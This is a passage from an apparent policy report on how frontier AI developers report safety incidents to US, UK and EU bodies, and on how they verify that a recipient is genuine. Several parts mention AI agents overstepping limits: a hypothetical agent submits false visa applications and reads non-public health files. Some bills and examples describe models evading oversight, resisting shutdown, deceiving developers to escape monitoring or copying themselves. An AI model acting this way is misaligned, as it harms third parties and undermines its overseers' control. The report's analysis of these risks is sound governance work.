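The guidance names the recipients more precisely than the 9 October statement did, but reporting to CAISSI and the NSA is still voluntary. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from May, distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated government body, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. By these definitions, CAISSI and the NSA have invited information sharing, although the title of practice 9 makes it sound like reporting.

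Green expects the practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. That could give them some force, because a company in court might have to explain why it ignored official advice about incidents. It would also give companies a reason to be careful about what they write down. Hoefer notes that a candid report, which would show what engineers knew and when, would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident.

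The organisations that agents attack have less guidance. Practice 8 tells developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, including systems it used only to reach another target. But the document is mainly for companies that train or test agents, and neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia was doing that when an agent reached its systems. The TechRadar commentary advises such organisations to make themselves easy to contact and to file their own reports with CISA, law enforcement and any online platform that the agent misused. The author's company sells security services to such organisations, so he has an interest in the advice. But a victim's report would give CISA an account that does not depend on the developer's logs.

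According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to update its main handbook on incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and another might cover misuse, malfunctions and other harmful actions. NIST has set no deadline for either part. CAISSI may struggle to handle many voluntary reports, since its budget is $10 million a year and, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it has no permanent leader.

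### Since October

The Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which includes members from the FBI, on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and be the department's main point of contact with the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Companies have no duty to send the task force incident reports, but whatever they tell the White House force could reach prosecutors.

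The Super Intelligence Force met again on 12 November. Michael described progress on national standards for how AI developers should report safety incidents, according to CNA. Members also discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences.

Press accounts differ on who would benefit from that protection. Shorouk News, an Egyptian newspaper summarizing Bloomberg's reporting, says in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies that suffer attacks because AI has overwhelmed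 their defences. CNA's account fits Geller's better. If Geller is right, Hugging Face could have benefited from the relief after the July attack, but OpenAI could not. In either case, the task force was only encouraging agencies to hold back, and an agency could later decide not to.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which legally protects companies that monitor their networks and share information about threats, was due to expire in December 2026. Without it, a company might hesitate to hand over the network records that would support a report to CISA.

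On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and set up an internal safety team by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each board should meet by then to review compliance. These steps could help companies detect incidents sooner, which would have shortened the longest delay in both the Medicare and Philadelphia cases. The published deadlines did not include one for opening a reporting channel.

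### The bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill would require frontier AI developers to report dangerous activity to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering it. After the most serious reports, such as evidence that a model can improve itself without human help, Commerce would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and the chairs of relevant committees.

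Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, which reproduces Moran's announcement, lists the other reportable events, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, the ability to attack critical infrastructure, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A company could file an incomplete first report and add to it later. Commerce could share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and the bill includes protections for sensitive information.

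The duty would be wider than California's, because a developer would have to report stolen weights or an attempt to avoid oversight even if no one was hurt. It would also cover capabilities that a model had shown but not yet used. Commerce would choose the covered models by their capabilities instead of their training compute, after consulting developers, researchers and security officials. This avoids the weaknesses of a compute threshold, but the duty would have little effect until Commerce worked out how to measure capabilities and designated the first models.

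The list might still not cover the visa applications. The model went beyond its task, but it does not seem to have been trying to evade its supervisors, and the form was open to the public. The applications would count as a control incident under the federal guidance regardless of the model's intent, so its definition is better for this kind of case.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have a rival proposal, a discussion draft of 4 June called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to report critical safety incidents "to the government", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also establish CAISSI, then still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in statute and give it up to $100 million a year, ten times its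 present budget. The centre would then be a natural recipient of the reports, but its tasks in the draft are to evaluate models and develop voluntary standards.

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills for different committees. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July and sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It would require developers of the most capable systems to report safety incidents, publish information about their models and accept reviews by independent organisations. By mid-September the House had not voted on any part of the package. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined bill could be ready for a vote in December.

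The package would also displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Trahan's office. Developers would have a single national reporting duty instead. But if the state duties ended when the bill became law and the federal recipient needed a year to write its rules, companies would have no binding duty to report to anyone during that year. Congress could prevent this by keeping the state duties in force until the federal recipient can accept reports.

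Commerce's role would also grow under a bill that Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The department would accredit outside auditors and create a post to oversee AI security, according to a news report on the website of Lieu's office. It already has CAISSI's testers and the survey staff who handled compute notices under Biden's order. But the White House force has given the work on incident reporting to a Pentagon official, so Congress and the White House may choose different recipients for the reports.

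### One model, two governments, one day

Suppose that on Monday 11 January 2027 a developer in California is testing an unreleased agent on practice websites. In the morning the agent submits a dozen false applications through a federal agency's real website. In the afternoon it finds a flaw in the New York State health department's website and reads non-public files about hospital budgets. Staff notice at 4 pm and stop the run. Nobody is hurt, no model weights leave the company, and the rules have not changed since early December 2026.

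| Who should hear | Why | When | Is a report due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The federal agency | Practice 8 and the 9 October statement | At once | Expected |
| New York's health department | Practice 8 and the 9 October statement | At once | Expected |
| The Super Intelligence Force | The 9 October statement | At once | Expected, though it has named no channel |
| CISA | Practice 9, for the health department's website | As soon as possible | Expected; due only if a cybersecurity law covers the developer |
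| Law enforcement | Possible unlawful access to a computer | As soon as possible | Expected |
| CAISSI and the NSA's centre | Practice 9, for both events | After any mandatory reports | Voluntary |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | By 26 January | Probably not |
| New York's financial regulator | RAISE Act | By 14 January | Probably not |
| The public | Practice 10 | As early as feasible | Voluntary |

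On these facts, AI laws probably don't require the developer to send any of the nine notices. Both state laws specify a recipient and a deadline, but neither the false applications nor the budget files are likely to meet the laws' definitions. The event could fall within California's fourth category if there were evidence that the agent had deceived its own developer to escape monitoring. The developer would need to read the agent's logs to rule that out.

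CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyber incidents, does not obviously help either. According to Mondaq's *PERSPECTIVE*, the law will require organisations in critical sectors to report a serious attack to CISA within 72 hours once the agency's final rule takes effect. That duty falls on the organisation attacked, so if the law applied here, the health department would have to report, and it could do so only after the developer had told it what had happened.

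For the federal agencies, the health department intrusion is both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, while the false applications may be only a control incident. If the developer reported only the hacked website to CISA, CISA would not learn that the same AI agent had misled a federal office that morning. The developer could prevent this by sending every federal recipient the same description of the whole run, with the same reference number.

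The developer should call the two victims first, because they can close the flaw and discard the false applications. It can use telephone numbers it has looked up independently, then send the written account to the other recipients that evening. It should also record whom it contacted and when, because a White House force demands "immediate" notice without defining the word and may later dispute the timing.

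The developer's reporting duties would change if the agent had altered the health department's files and a patient had been injured as a result. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes injury, so the developer would have until 26 January to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If the altered files still put other patients in imminent danger, it would have 24 hours to warn a suitable authority, perhaps the police in New York. It would also have to notify New York's regulator by Thursday.

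If Moran's bill were law and covered the model, the developer might also have to report to Commerce by 18 January, and Commerce would have to tell Congress about a serious case no later than 20 January. That deadline would run from the day the developer discovered the danger, even if no one had been injured.

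## Should an AI safety institute be the designated recipient?

CAISSI, the American AI safety institute, already receives voluntary reports of control incidents from companies. Legislators could make these reports mandatory, and other governments could require companies to report to their own institutes. Most governments would not have to create a new body. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study by the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, found that most of 24 countries had relatively well-prepared institutions. But fewer than 30% of the 24 had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

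An institute can usually understand a report better than any other public body. It is less clear whether an institute could respond at night, persuade other agencies to act, or handle a report that embarrasses the government.

### Expertise and access

People who have already tested a model can judge a report about it more quickly. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISSI, then called CAISI, access to their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

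If one of these companies reported that its agent had submitted real visa applications, the centre's testers could show the same model another broken practice page and count how often it searched for the real one. A regulator without access would have to ask for the documentation and then rely on the company's account of how the model behaves.

CAISI also has skilled staff. Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that they are widely thought to include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making models pursue the goals their developers intend.

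### Would companies be more candid?

Companies may also tell an institute more because it cannot punish them. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, point out that companies may have fewer concerns about reporting to NIST, which houses CAISI, because it is not a regulator. American pilots report their mistakes to NASA instead of their regulator for a similar reason.

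There is little evidence so far that AI companies behave this way. They have handed over unreleased models for testing, but a company can quietly fix a weakness found before release, whereas an incident report describes a failure that has already happened. When OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach, it did not write to Australia's AI Safety Institute, whose job was testing, not enforcement.

Candour also depends on who else may see the report. CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's technology days before the controls took it offline, though the results apparently had little influence on the decision. A company that told CAISSI about a dangerous capability would be telling a department that can stop it from selling the model abroad. An institute's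 lack of enforcement powers therefore protects a company only if the law also limits what the institute may pass on.

### What an institute lacks

An institute that relies on voluntary access cannot require companies to answer its questions. According to Transformer, no federal agency or AI company is legally obliged to listen to CAISSI, and no statute sets out its responsibilities. If a company sent a vague report and ignored the follow-up questions, CAISSI could do nothing. If it pressed too hard, it might lose access to the company's next model, which it needs for its main work.

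The institute might also have to investigate its own mistakes. If its staff tested a model in March and found nothing alarming, a serious incident in June would suggest that they had missed something. They might still handle the incident report honestly, but another body should be able to read it too.

Incidents also happen outside office hours, and no law requires the American or British institute to staff a desk at night. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays. Kraprayoon and colleagues budget $400,000 for each employee in a reporting office, so the desk would cost about $2 million a year. That is a fifth of CAISI's $10 million appropriation, and it would cover only the staff who answer, not the experts who analyse the reports.

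### CAISSI and the White House

Three people have led CAISI since April 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days in the job. Some attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs the Commerce Department office that oversees the centre, then became acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*.

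In June, the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. By November it still had no permanent director, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Both officials were anonymous, but CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information, supports their account. It describes a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

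The White House official behind that account said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with Commerce. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument has some force, since CAISI's tests had little effect on the June export decision, which the president's advisers fought over among themselves. Kratsios also told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

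Influence would help CAISSI act on a report, but a recipient must also be willing to pass on a report that the president's advisers would prefer to suppress. It is a bad sign that publication of the assessments stopped and Congress had to ask why in August. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, warns that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. A CAISSI run from the White House might respond quickly to a report about a cyberattack and ignore one about a model that discriminates against job applicants.

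Congress could give the centre firmer legal standing. On 25 June the House science committee advanced a bill to establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, H.R. 9363, would also double the centre's funding to $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure in committee but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the exact cost.

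A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but H.R. 9363 would mainly let it continue its present work and would not require companies to report to it. The bill also orders a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety.

The bill lapses unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. The centre's funding may fare better than most of the agenda, because the committee's vote was unanimous and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have backed the $100 million.

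### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain founded its institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025 to reflect a greater focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Transformer estimates that it has almost six times CAISSI's funding and more than three times its staff, while the Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times CAISSI's. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer adds $5 million a year from a government loan to CAISSI's $10 million. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

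The British institute's work is also easier for outsiders to see than CAISI's. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the country's cyber defence agency, and contributes to regulators' work.

The UK institute has no more legal power than CAISI and cannot order a developer to hand over a model or report an incident. Ministers promised in 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has passed no such law. A company could therefore hide a failure from the institute by not reporting it, however good the institute's staff are.

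| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | NIST, in the Commerce Department, with reported White House supervision | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| Yearly funding | $10 million, plus $5 million from a loan | About $80 million to $90 million |
| Leadership | Acting director since summer 2026 | Interim director appointed in September 2025 |
| Publication of findings | Halted in June 2026 | Continuing |
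| Power to demand a report | None | None |

The British institute is also close to its head of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. In July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the department that housed the institute and moved the institute into his own office's department. It still publishes, and developers still credit its findings, so closeness to a leader doesn't by itself silence an institute. CAISSI's halted publications and dismissed director are more worrying than its new reporting line. But the British institute's freedom also depends on ministers' choices, and a future prime minister could restrict it without asking Parliament.

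### Other possible recipients

A dedicated regulator can demand answers and fine companies that don't respond, as the EU AI Office can and Australia's planned regulator would. But companies may tell a regulator less than they would tell an institute, and it needs years to recruit people who can judge an advanced model. The AI Office reduces the staffing problem by employing its own evaluators, so a government can have both a regulator and technical staff. However, few countries could pay for a second team of experts in addition to their institute's.

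Emergency agencies already take calls at any hour and warn the public. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* cites a similar American body, the National Response Center, which takes reports of oil and chemical spills and passes them on. An emergency agency would be a good first contact if an AI agent had disabled a hospital's systems. It would be much less useful if a model had shown a new ability to deceive its testers, because there would be no evacuation or repair to organize.

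#### Cybersecurity agencies

CISA is already in contact with most of the organisations that an AI agent might attack. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy nonprofit, proposed making AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency for cyber threats. The designation would give AI companies access to federal help, often free, including incident response and information about threats. According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026), the proposal's co-author Jessica Maksimov chose CISA for its legal mission and its experience with eight other sectors. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted that agencies would fight over the lead role.

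CISA's position in Washington is uncertain. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found no role for CISA in the announcement of the Super Intelligence Force. Less than two weeks later, however, CISA helped write the federal guidance on control incidents. The legal protections for sharing cyber threat data expire on 11 December. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that the House had voted to extend them through 2035, in a defence bill that the Senate had not yet debated.

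House Republicans also want CISA to house a board that would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board could not regulate anyone, and its findings could not make anyone liable. These limits would give companies some of the reassurance that supporters expect from an AI safety institute. But each investigation would require a majority vote of the board's members, so the board would be better suited to the months after an incident than to an immediate response.

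#### Trade, intelligence and nuclear agencies

Kraprayoon and colleagues recommended that reports of dangerous capabilities go to BIS, the export-control bureau, mainly because it already received such reports under Biden's executive order. BIS lost that advantage when President Trump revoked the order. It would still suit compute notices, but its power over exports makes it a poor choice for frank reports of dangerous capabilities.

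An intelligence agency can compare a company's report with secret information about foreign hackers or weapons programmes. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to their most capable models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. A company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

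The NSA could therefore delay a release, which CAISSI cannot do, and its staff have the security clearances that outside testers lack. But it would be a poor sole recipient of incident reports. The public and foreign governments would learn little from its files, and an agency that collects foreign intelligence might want to exploit a newly discovered software flaw before telling the software's owner.

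The Energy Department can test AI in classified facilities at its national laboratories, which also employ the experts who look after American nuclear weapons. If someone reported that a model had worked out part of a weapon design, those experts could check the claim without circulating the details more widely. The department's AI office was much smaller than the other candidates in 2024, so Kraprayoon and colleagues thought it would need careful planning to take on general reporting.

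### Kolt and colleagues' scheme

Kolt and colleagues propose that government receive all the disclosed information, and that other developers and independent experts receive only the information on risks and on "mitigations", which covers safeguards, security standards and the checks a company makes on its staff and customers.

Suppose a developer discovers that its model can write working malware. It would share evidence of this ability and a description of its defences with the government, other developers and outside experts. It would tell only the government which cloud providers and data centres it had used for training and which known flaws remained in its software. An incident report to the other developers and experts would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, data and computing power.

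Companies could also choose which government bodies to tell, and might report an especially dangerous capability to only some of them. Possible American recipients in 2024 included the AI safety institute, the White House science office, the National Security Council, BIS and the Federal Trade Commission. Kolt and colleagues accept that governments would need considerable time and talent to become good recipients.

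#### Reciprocity between developers

Under reciprocity, a developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own. If five companies each shared one serious failure, each would learn about four others. A sixth company that stayed out would learn about none, so it could not free-ride and would have a reason to join.

A company could still join and share only trivial findings. Kolt and colleagues suggest that companies pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. But whoever judges good faith would need to know what a company had left out. Reciprocity could also harm the public, because an excluded company might repeat a failure that its rivals already knew how to prevent. Urgent warnings should therefore go to every developer, including those that have contributed nothing.

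The scheme would hide a company's name from other developers and experts when a report could damage the company's reputation, but government bodies with good security would still see it. Hiding the name would be hard in a small industry. If a report described a test that only one company runs, that company's competitors would know who wrote it.

#### The role of outside experts

Independent experts would receive the same safety information as the participating developers and would advise the government on what to ask for. They would need knowledge that officials lack, strong information security, and a habit of looking for ways someone could abuse a system. For example, a virologist could tell an institute of computer scientists that a model's routine-looking answer about growing cells solved a problem that normally stops amateurs.

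The division between recipients is weak because it depends more on commercial sensitivity than on danger. In the biosecurity example, only government would receive the list of biology papers used in training, but government, competitors and outside experts would all receive the results of tests on whether the model can help someone make a pandemic pathogen. Kolt and colleagues recognise that malicious people could intercept reports or that recipients could misuse them. But the most dangerous results need a separate rule that limits them to a few named people, whatever their commercial value.

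### Coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities

Kolt and colleagues leave the developer to work out which agency should receive which report. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a think-tank proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives that task to a government coordinator.

The finder, usually the developer, would send a standard form through a secure online system. The coordinator would check what kind of danger the report described and how urgent it was, perhaps using a scale like CISA's for software flaws, whose categories include "Track", "Attend" and "Act". It would then send the report to a standing working group for that danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A lead agency would verify the claim and organise the response with other agencies and companies. If hundreds or thousands of lives were at risk, the matter would go to the president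 and the National Security Council.

Standing groups matter because agencies would know in advance whom to work with. Channels for cyber threats already exist, but according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, government and industry have none for sharing information about biological risks. A company that finds a dangerous biological capability has no equivalent of CISA to call, so it would benefit more than most from a coordinator that knew the right people.

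Some dangers, such as a model that copies itself to other computers or hides its behaviour from its developer, do not clearly fall to the health, energy or cybersecurity authorities. The coordinator would lead the response to these until a better agency emerged. Several of the 2026 incidents are of this kind, so the coordinator's office would need its own experts on how models behave. That need is the best argument for placing the office inside an institute, or at least beside one.

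Under the proposal, the coordinator needs technical expertise, good relationships with companies and agencies, impartiality and strong security. CAISSI has the expertise and the company relationships. Its relationships with other agencies look weaker, since officials made the June decisions largely without it, and its impartiality is now in doubt. In 2024, the proposal identified no obvious host for the coordinator among BIS, the institute, CISA and the Energy Department, and each of the four has since lost some of its advantages or gained none.

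#### What the office would cost

Kraprayoon and colleagues set out a first-year budget of $8 million for 15 staff to handle between 100 and 1,000 capability reports a year. Of this, $6 million is for salaries and other staff costs, $1.5 million for reporting systems, and $500,000 for meetings and training.

The same office could probably handle incident reports at first. American developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026, a rate of about 90 a year. Near misses and cases that companies have kept quiet would add to that, but nobody knows by how much.

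The reporting office would be a small expense for a government, but it would take 80% of CAISSI's appropriation and leave $2 million for testing models. H.R. 9363 would add $10 million a year, and most of that would go to the office. The British institute could create an office of the same size for about a tenth of its budget.

If no government office can do the work, the memo suggests using an independent organisation such as MITRE or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, both of which run research centres for the federal government. That would put some distance between the reports and the White House. But the organisation would need legal protection from competition law before passing information among rival companies, and it would still depend on agencies to act.

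### What each disclosure requires

The table compares six common disclosures. The judgements about institutes assume their present powers and staff.

| Disclosure | Abilities the recipient needs | Could an institute handle it alone? | Body to lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute notice | Compare it with chip and cloud records; protect business plans; penalise silence | No, because it could not find a missing notice | Regulator or export-control bureau |
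| New hacking capability | Repeat the test; warn network operators; organise repairs | It could repeat the test but not organise the repairs | Cyber agency, with the institute |
| New biological or nuclear capability | Protect classified or dangerous details; consult specialists | Only with cleared staff and outside experts | Health or nuclear specialists, with the institute |
| Incident still under way | Answer at any hour; reach the victim; help to stop the harm | No, without a duty desk | Cyber or emergency agency |
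| Finished incident or near miss | Read logs; test the model again; spot patterns across companies | Mostly, if companies cooperate | Institute |
| Theft of model weights | Trace the thief; warn allies; judge what the model can do | It could judge only the model | Police and intelligence agencies |

An AI safety institute is useful for at least five of the six disclosures but should lead on only one. That is a reason to guarantee it a copy of almost every report without making it the sole recipient. Near misses and incidents that are already over would still give it plenty of work, because they are probably the most numerous disclosures and the least likely to interest any other agency.

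### One front door or several?

A single recipient would help most when a company does not know whom to tell. In the example of January 2027, the developer could have called its two victims and one federal desk, which would have passed the notice to the Super Intelligence Force, CISA, CAISSI and the NSA. Companies would fill in one form and deal with one set of officials. Those officials would also see reports from every developer, so they could notice that five models had failed in the same way.

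The desk would also be a single point of failure. If it missed an email, as Services Australia did for a day and a half, no other office would know about it. If hackers broke into it, they could read every company's most dangerous findings. If the White House wanted to suppress a report, it would need to pressure only one office.

Having several recipients would avoid these dangers, but a company would then have to decide what kind of problem it had before it finished investigating. If its agent found a flaw in the software of a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, the company might tell the cyber agency and not think to tell the health authorities. Small companies would make this mistake more often than OpenAI or Google, because they have fewer lawyers and no regular contacts in government.

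A desk that receives short notices and passes them on seems better than either alternative. The first notice needs to include only the company, the model, the kind of event, the time and whether the danger continues. The specialist agency can then collect the logs or test results directly from the company. Under the think tank's proposal, the coordinator would also collect only the information it needs to sort reports, which would leave little for a hacker to steal. Reporting to the desk would be a minimum requirement, so a company could still call a contact elsewhere.

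In the United States, CISA currently looks like the best place for this desk, with CAISI staff on call to analyse reports about model behaviour. CISA already passes warnings between agencies and companies, and CAISI could avoid spending its testing budget on the desk. This judgement depends on Congress renewing the protections for sharing cyber information, and on the White House giving CISA a larger role than it had in October. In Britain, the AI Security Institute has enough money to run a desk itself, and the National Cyber Security Centre could take urgent calls about attacks.

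In either country, a statute should name the desk, require it to confirm receipt, and ensure that the institute receives every report about a model's behaviour. The company should also tell the victim directly. To reduce the risk that one office loses or suppresses a report, the system could automatically copy each notice to a second body outside the desk's chain of command, such as an inspector general, who investigates misconduct and waste inside an agency.

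## How can a company check that a recipient is genuine and authorised?

AI laws usually name the body that must receive a disclosure, but most give companies little help checking that a particular address, portal or official belongs to that body. The EU has published the most detailed arrangements. In the United States, California has a state portal, but at the federal level companies have little more than the names of several agencies.

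### What the laws and portals provide

According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two-week deadline for an EU compute notice can start before a model reaches the threshold, as soon as the provider knows that it will. A company planning a large training run therefore has time to find and test the reporting channel, but it gets no such warning of an incident.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* direct providers to send these notices through EU SEND, a platform for exchanging documents. Providers must also use it for reports of serious incidents and for the safety frameworks and model reports under the Code of Practice. The Commission's *EU SEND*, a guide for companies in competition cases, explains how the platform works. Users register beforehand and log in with two proofs of identity. The platform encrypts each message and computes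 a checksum, a short number that would change if anyone altered the file on the way.

These features mainly identify the sender to the Commission. The company relies on the web address to know that it has reached the Commission, because only EU bodies can use the europa.eu domain. In competition cases, the platform limits each transmission to 4 GB and each file to 100 MB, and does not support zip files. If the AI Office applies the same limits, a developer with very large agent logs will have to split them or deliver them on a disk.

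The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets stricter rules for cases where the Commission evaluates a model or considers fining its provider. Documents sent in either direction are digital and must carry a qualified electronic signature. An approved issuer checks the signatory's identity before providing the certificate behind the signature, so a company can check who signed a letter from the Commission. The regulation's stated scope does not include routine notices or incident reports.

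Under this regulation, a document counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement, so a file sent on Friday evening and acknowledged on Monday is officially received on Monday. A document that contains malware counts as not received, although the Commission must tell the sender and allow time to fix the problem. Under a similar rule for incident reports, a developer's report could count as not received because its evidence includes malicious code written by its own model. CISA avoids this problem by taking the report first. The sender then submits the malicious file on a separate form and links it to the report with the incident number, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026).

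California's SB 53 leaves the design of the reporting channel to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, an incident report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Cal OES web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, has a link and a QR code to a portal for both developers and members of the public. It gives no telephone number, encryption key or named official. The page's government address is some reassurance, but a QR code on a slide or leaflet could link to any site.

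Federal guidance on control incidents names two recipients, CAISSI and the NSA's centre, but The Vanguard USA's summary gives no address or key for either. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has not named a channel.

The Pentagon has a more demanding system for its contractors, who must report within 72 hours any cyber incident that affects certain defence information. According to *Report a Cyber Incident*, a page from the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center, contractors need an approved digital certificate to file a report, and those without one can email the centre or call its hotline. The certificate identifies the reporter, and the company can use the hotline as a second way to check the recipient. Some AI developers may soon face a similar deadline. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within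 72 hours.

### How a report reaches the wrong person

An impostor can copy an agency's website, write from an address that differs from the real one by a single letter, or contact the company first. After the AI Office's formal requests of August 2026, a forged request with a short deadline would look plausible to a compliance team. In 2025 someone used AI-generated voice messages to pose as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted several foreign ministers, so a familiar voice on an incoming call is weak evidence of who is speaking.

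Reorganisations make this fraud easier, because a false message saying that the reporting desk has moved would seem plausible. CAISSI has had three names since 2023, and Britain's AI Security Institute moved to a different department in July 2026.

An address can also be real but out of date. The Commission used to ask providers to write to a dedicated email address, but later told them to use EU SEND. Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the older instructions, so a company relying on this copy could send its notice to an address that the Commission no longer gives on its own page. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes a different AI Office mailbox, for companies that want to complain about the provider of a model they build on. Staff expect signed complaint forms there and might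 be slow to recognise an urgent report about an escaped agent.

Even a cybersecurity agency can fail to make its reporting channels clear. In 2026 Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, found access keys for CISA's cloud systems in a public code repository. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), nine notification emails went unanswered. Attempts to report the leak included an email to the contractor involved and a submission to a CISA platform for flaws that affect the wider community. CISA learned of the leak on 15 May, when a reporter asked about it. The agency admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined". Services Australia's inbox was easier to find, but OpenAI's email sat in it for a day and a half.

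A real official who lacks authority is harder to detect than an impostor, because they pass every identity check. Suppose a CAISSI scientist writes from a government account and asks for test results on behalf of a White House office. The company's agreement with CAISSI may not cover use by that office, so the company would need to ask CAISSI's lawyers, or whoever signed the agreement, before sending anything.

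Verification matters more when someone claims to be an evaluator. The Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model, demand access to its weights, and require the provider to disable logs that would record the evaluators' activity. An impostor who quoted these rules accurately could ask a company to hand over the weights and disable the logs. The Commission has to issue a decision that specifies the technical means, conditions and time limit for access. The company should obtain that decision, check its signature and confirm the expert's appointment with the Commission before it disables any logs.

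### Checking a recipient, step by step

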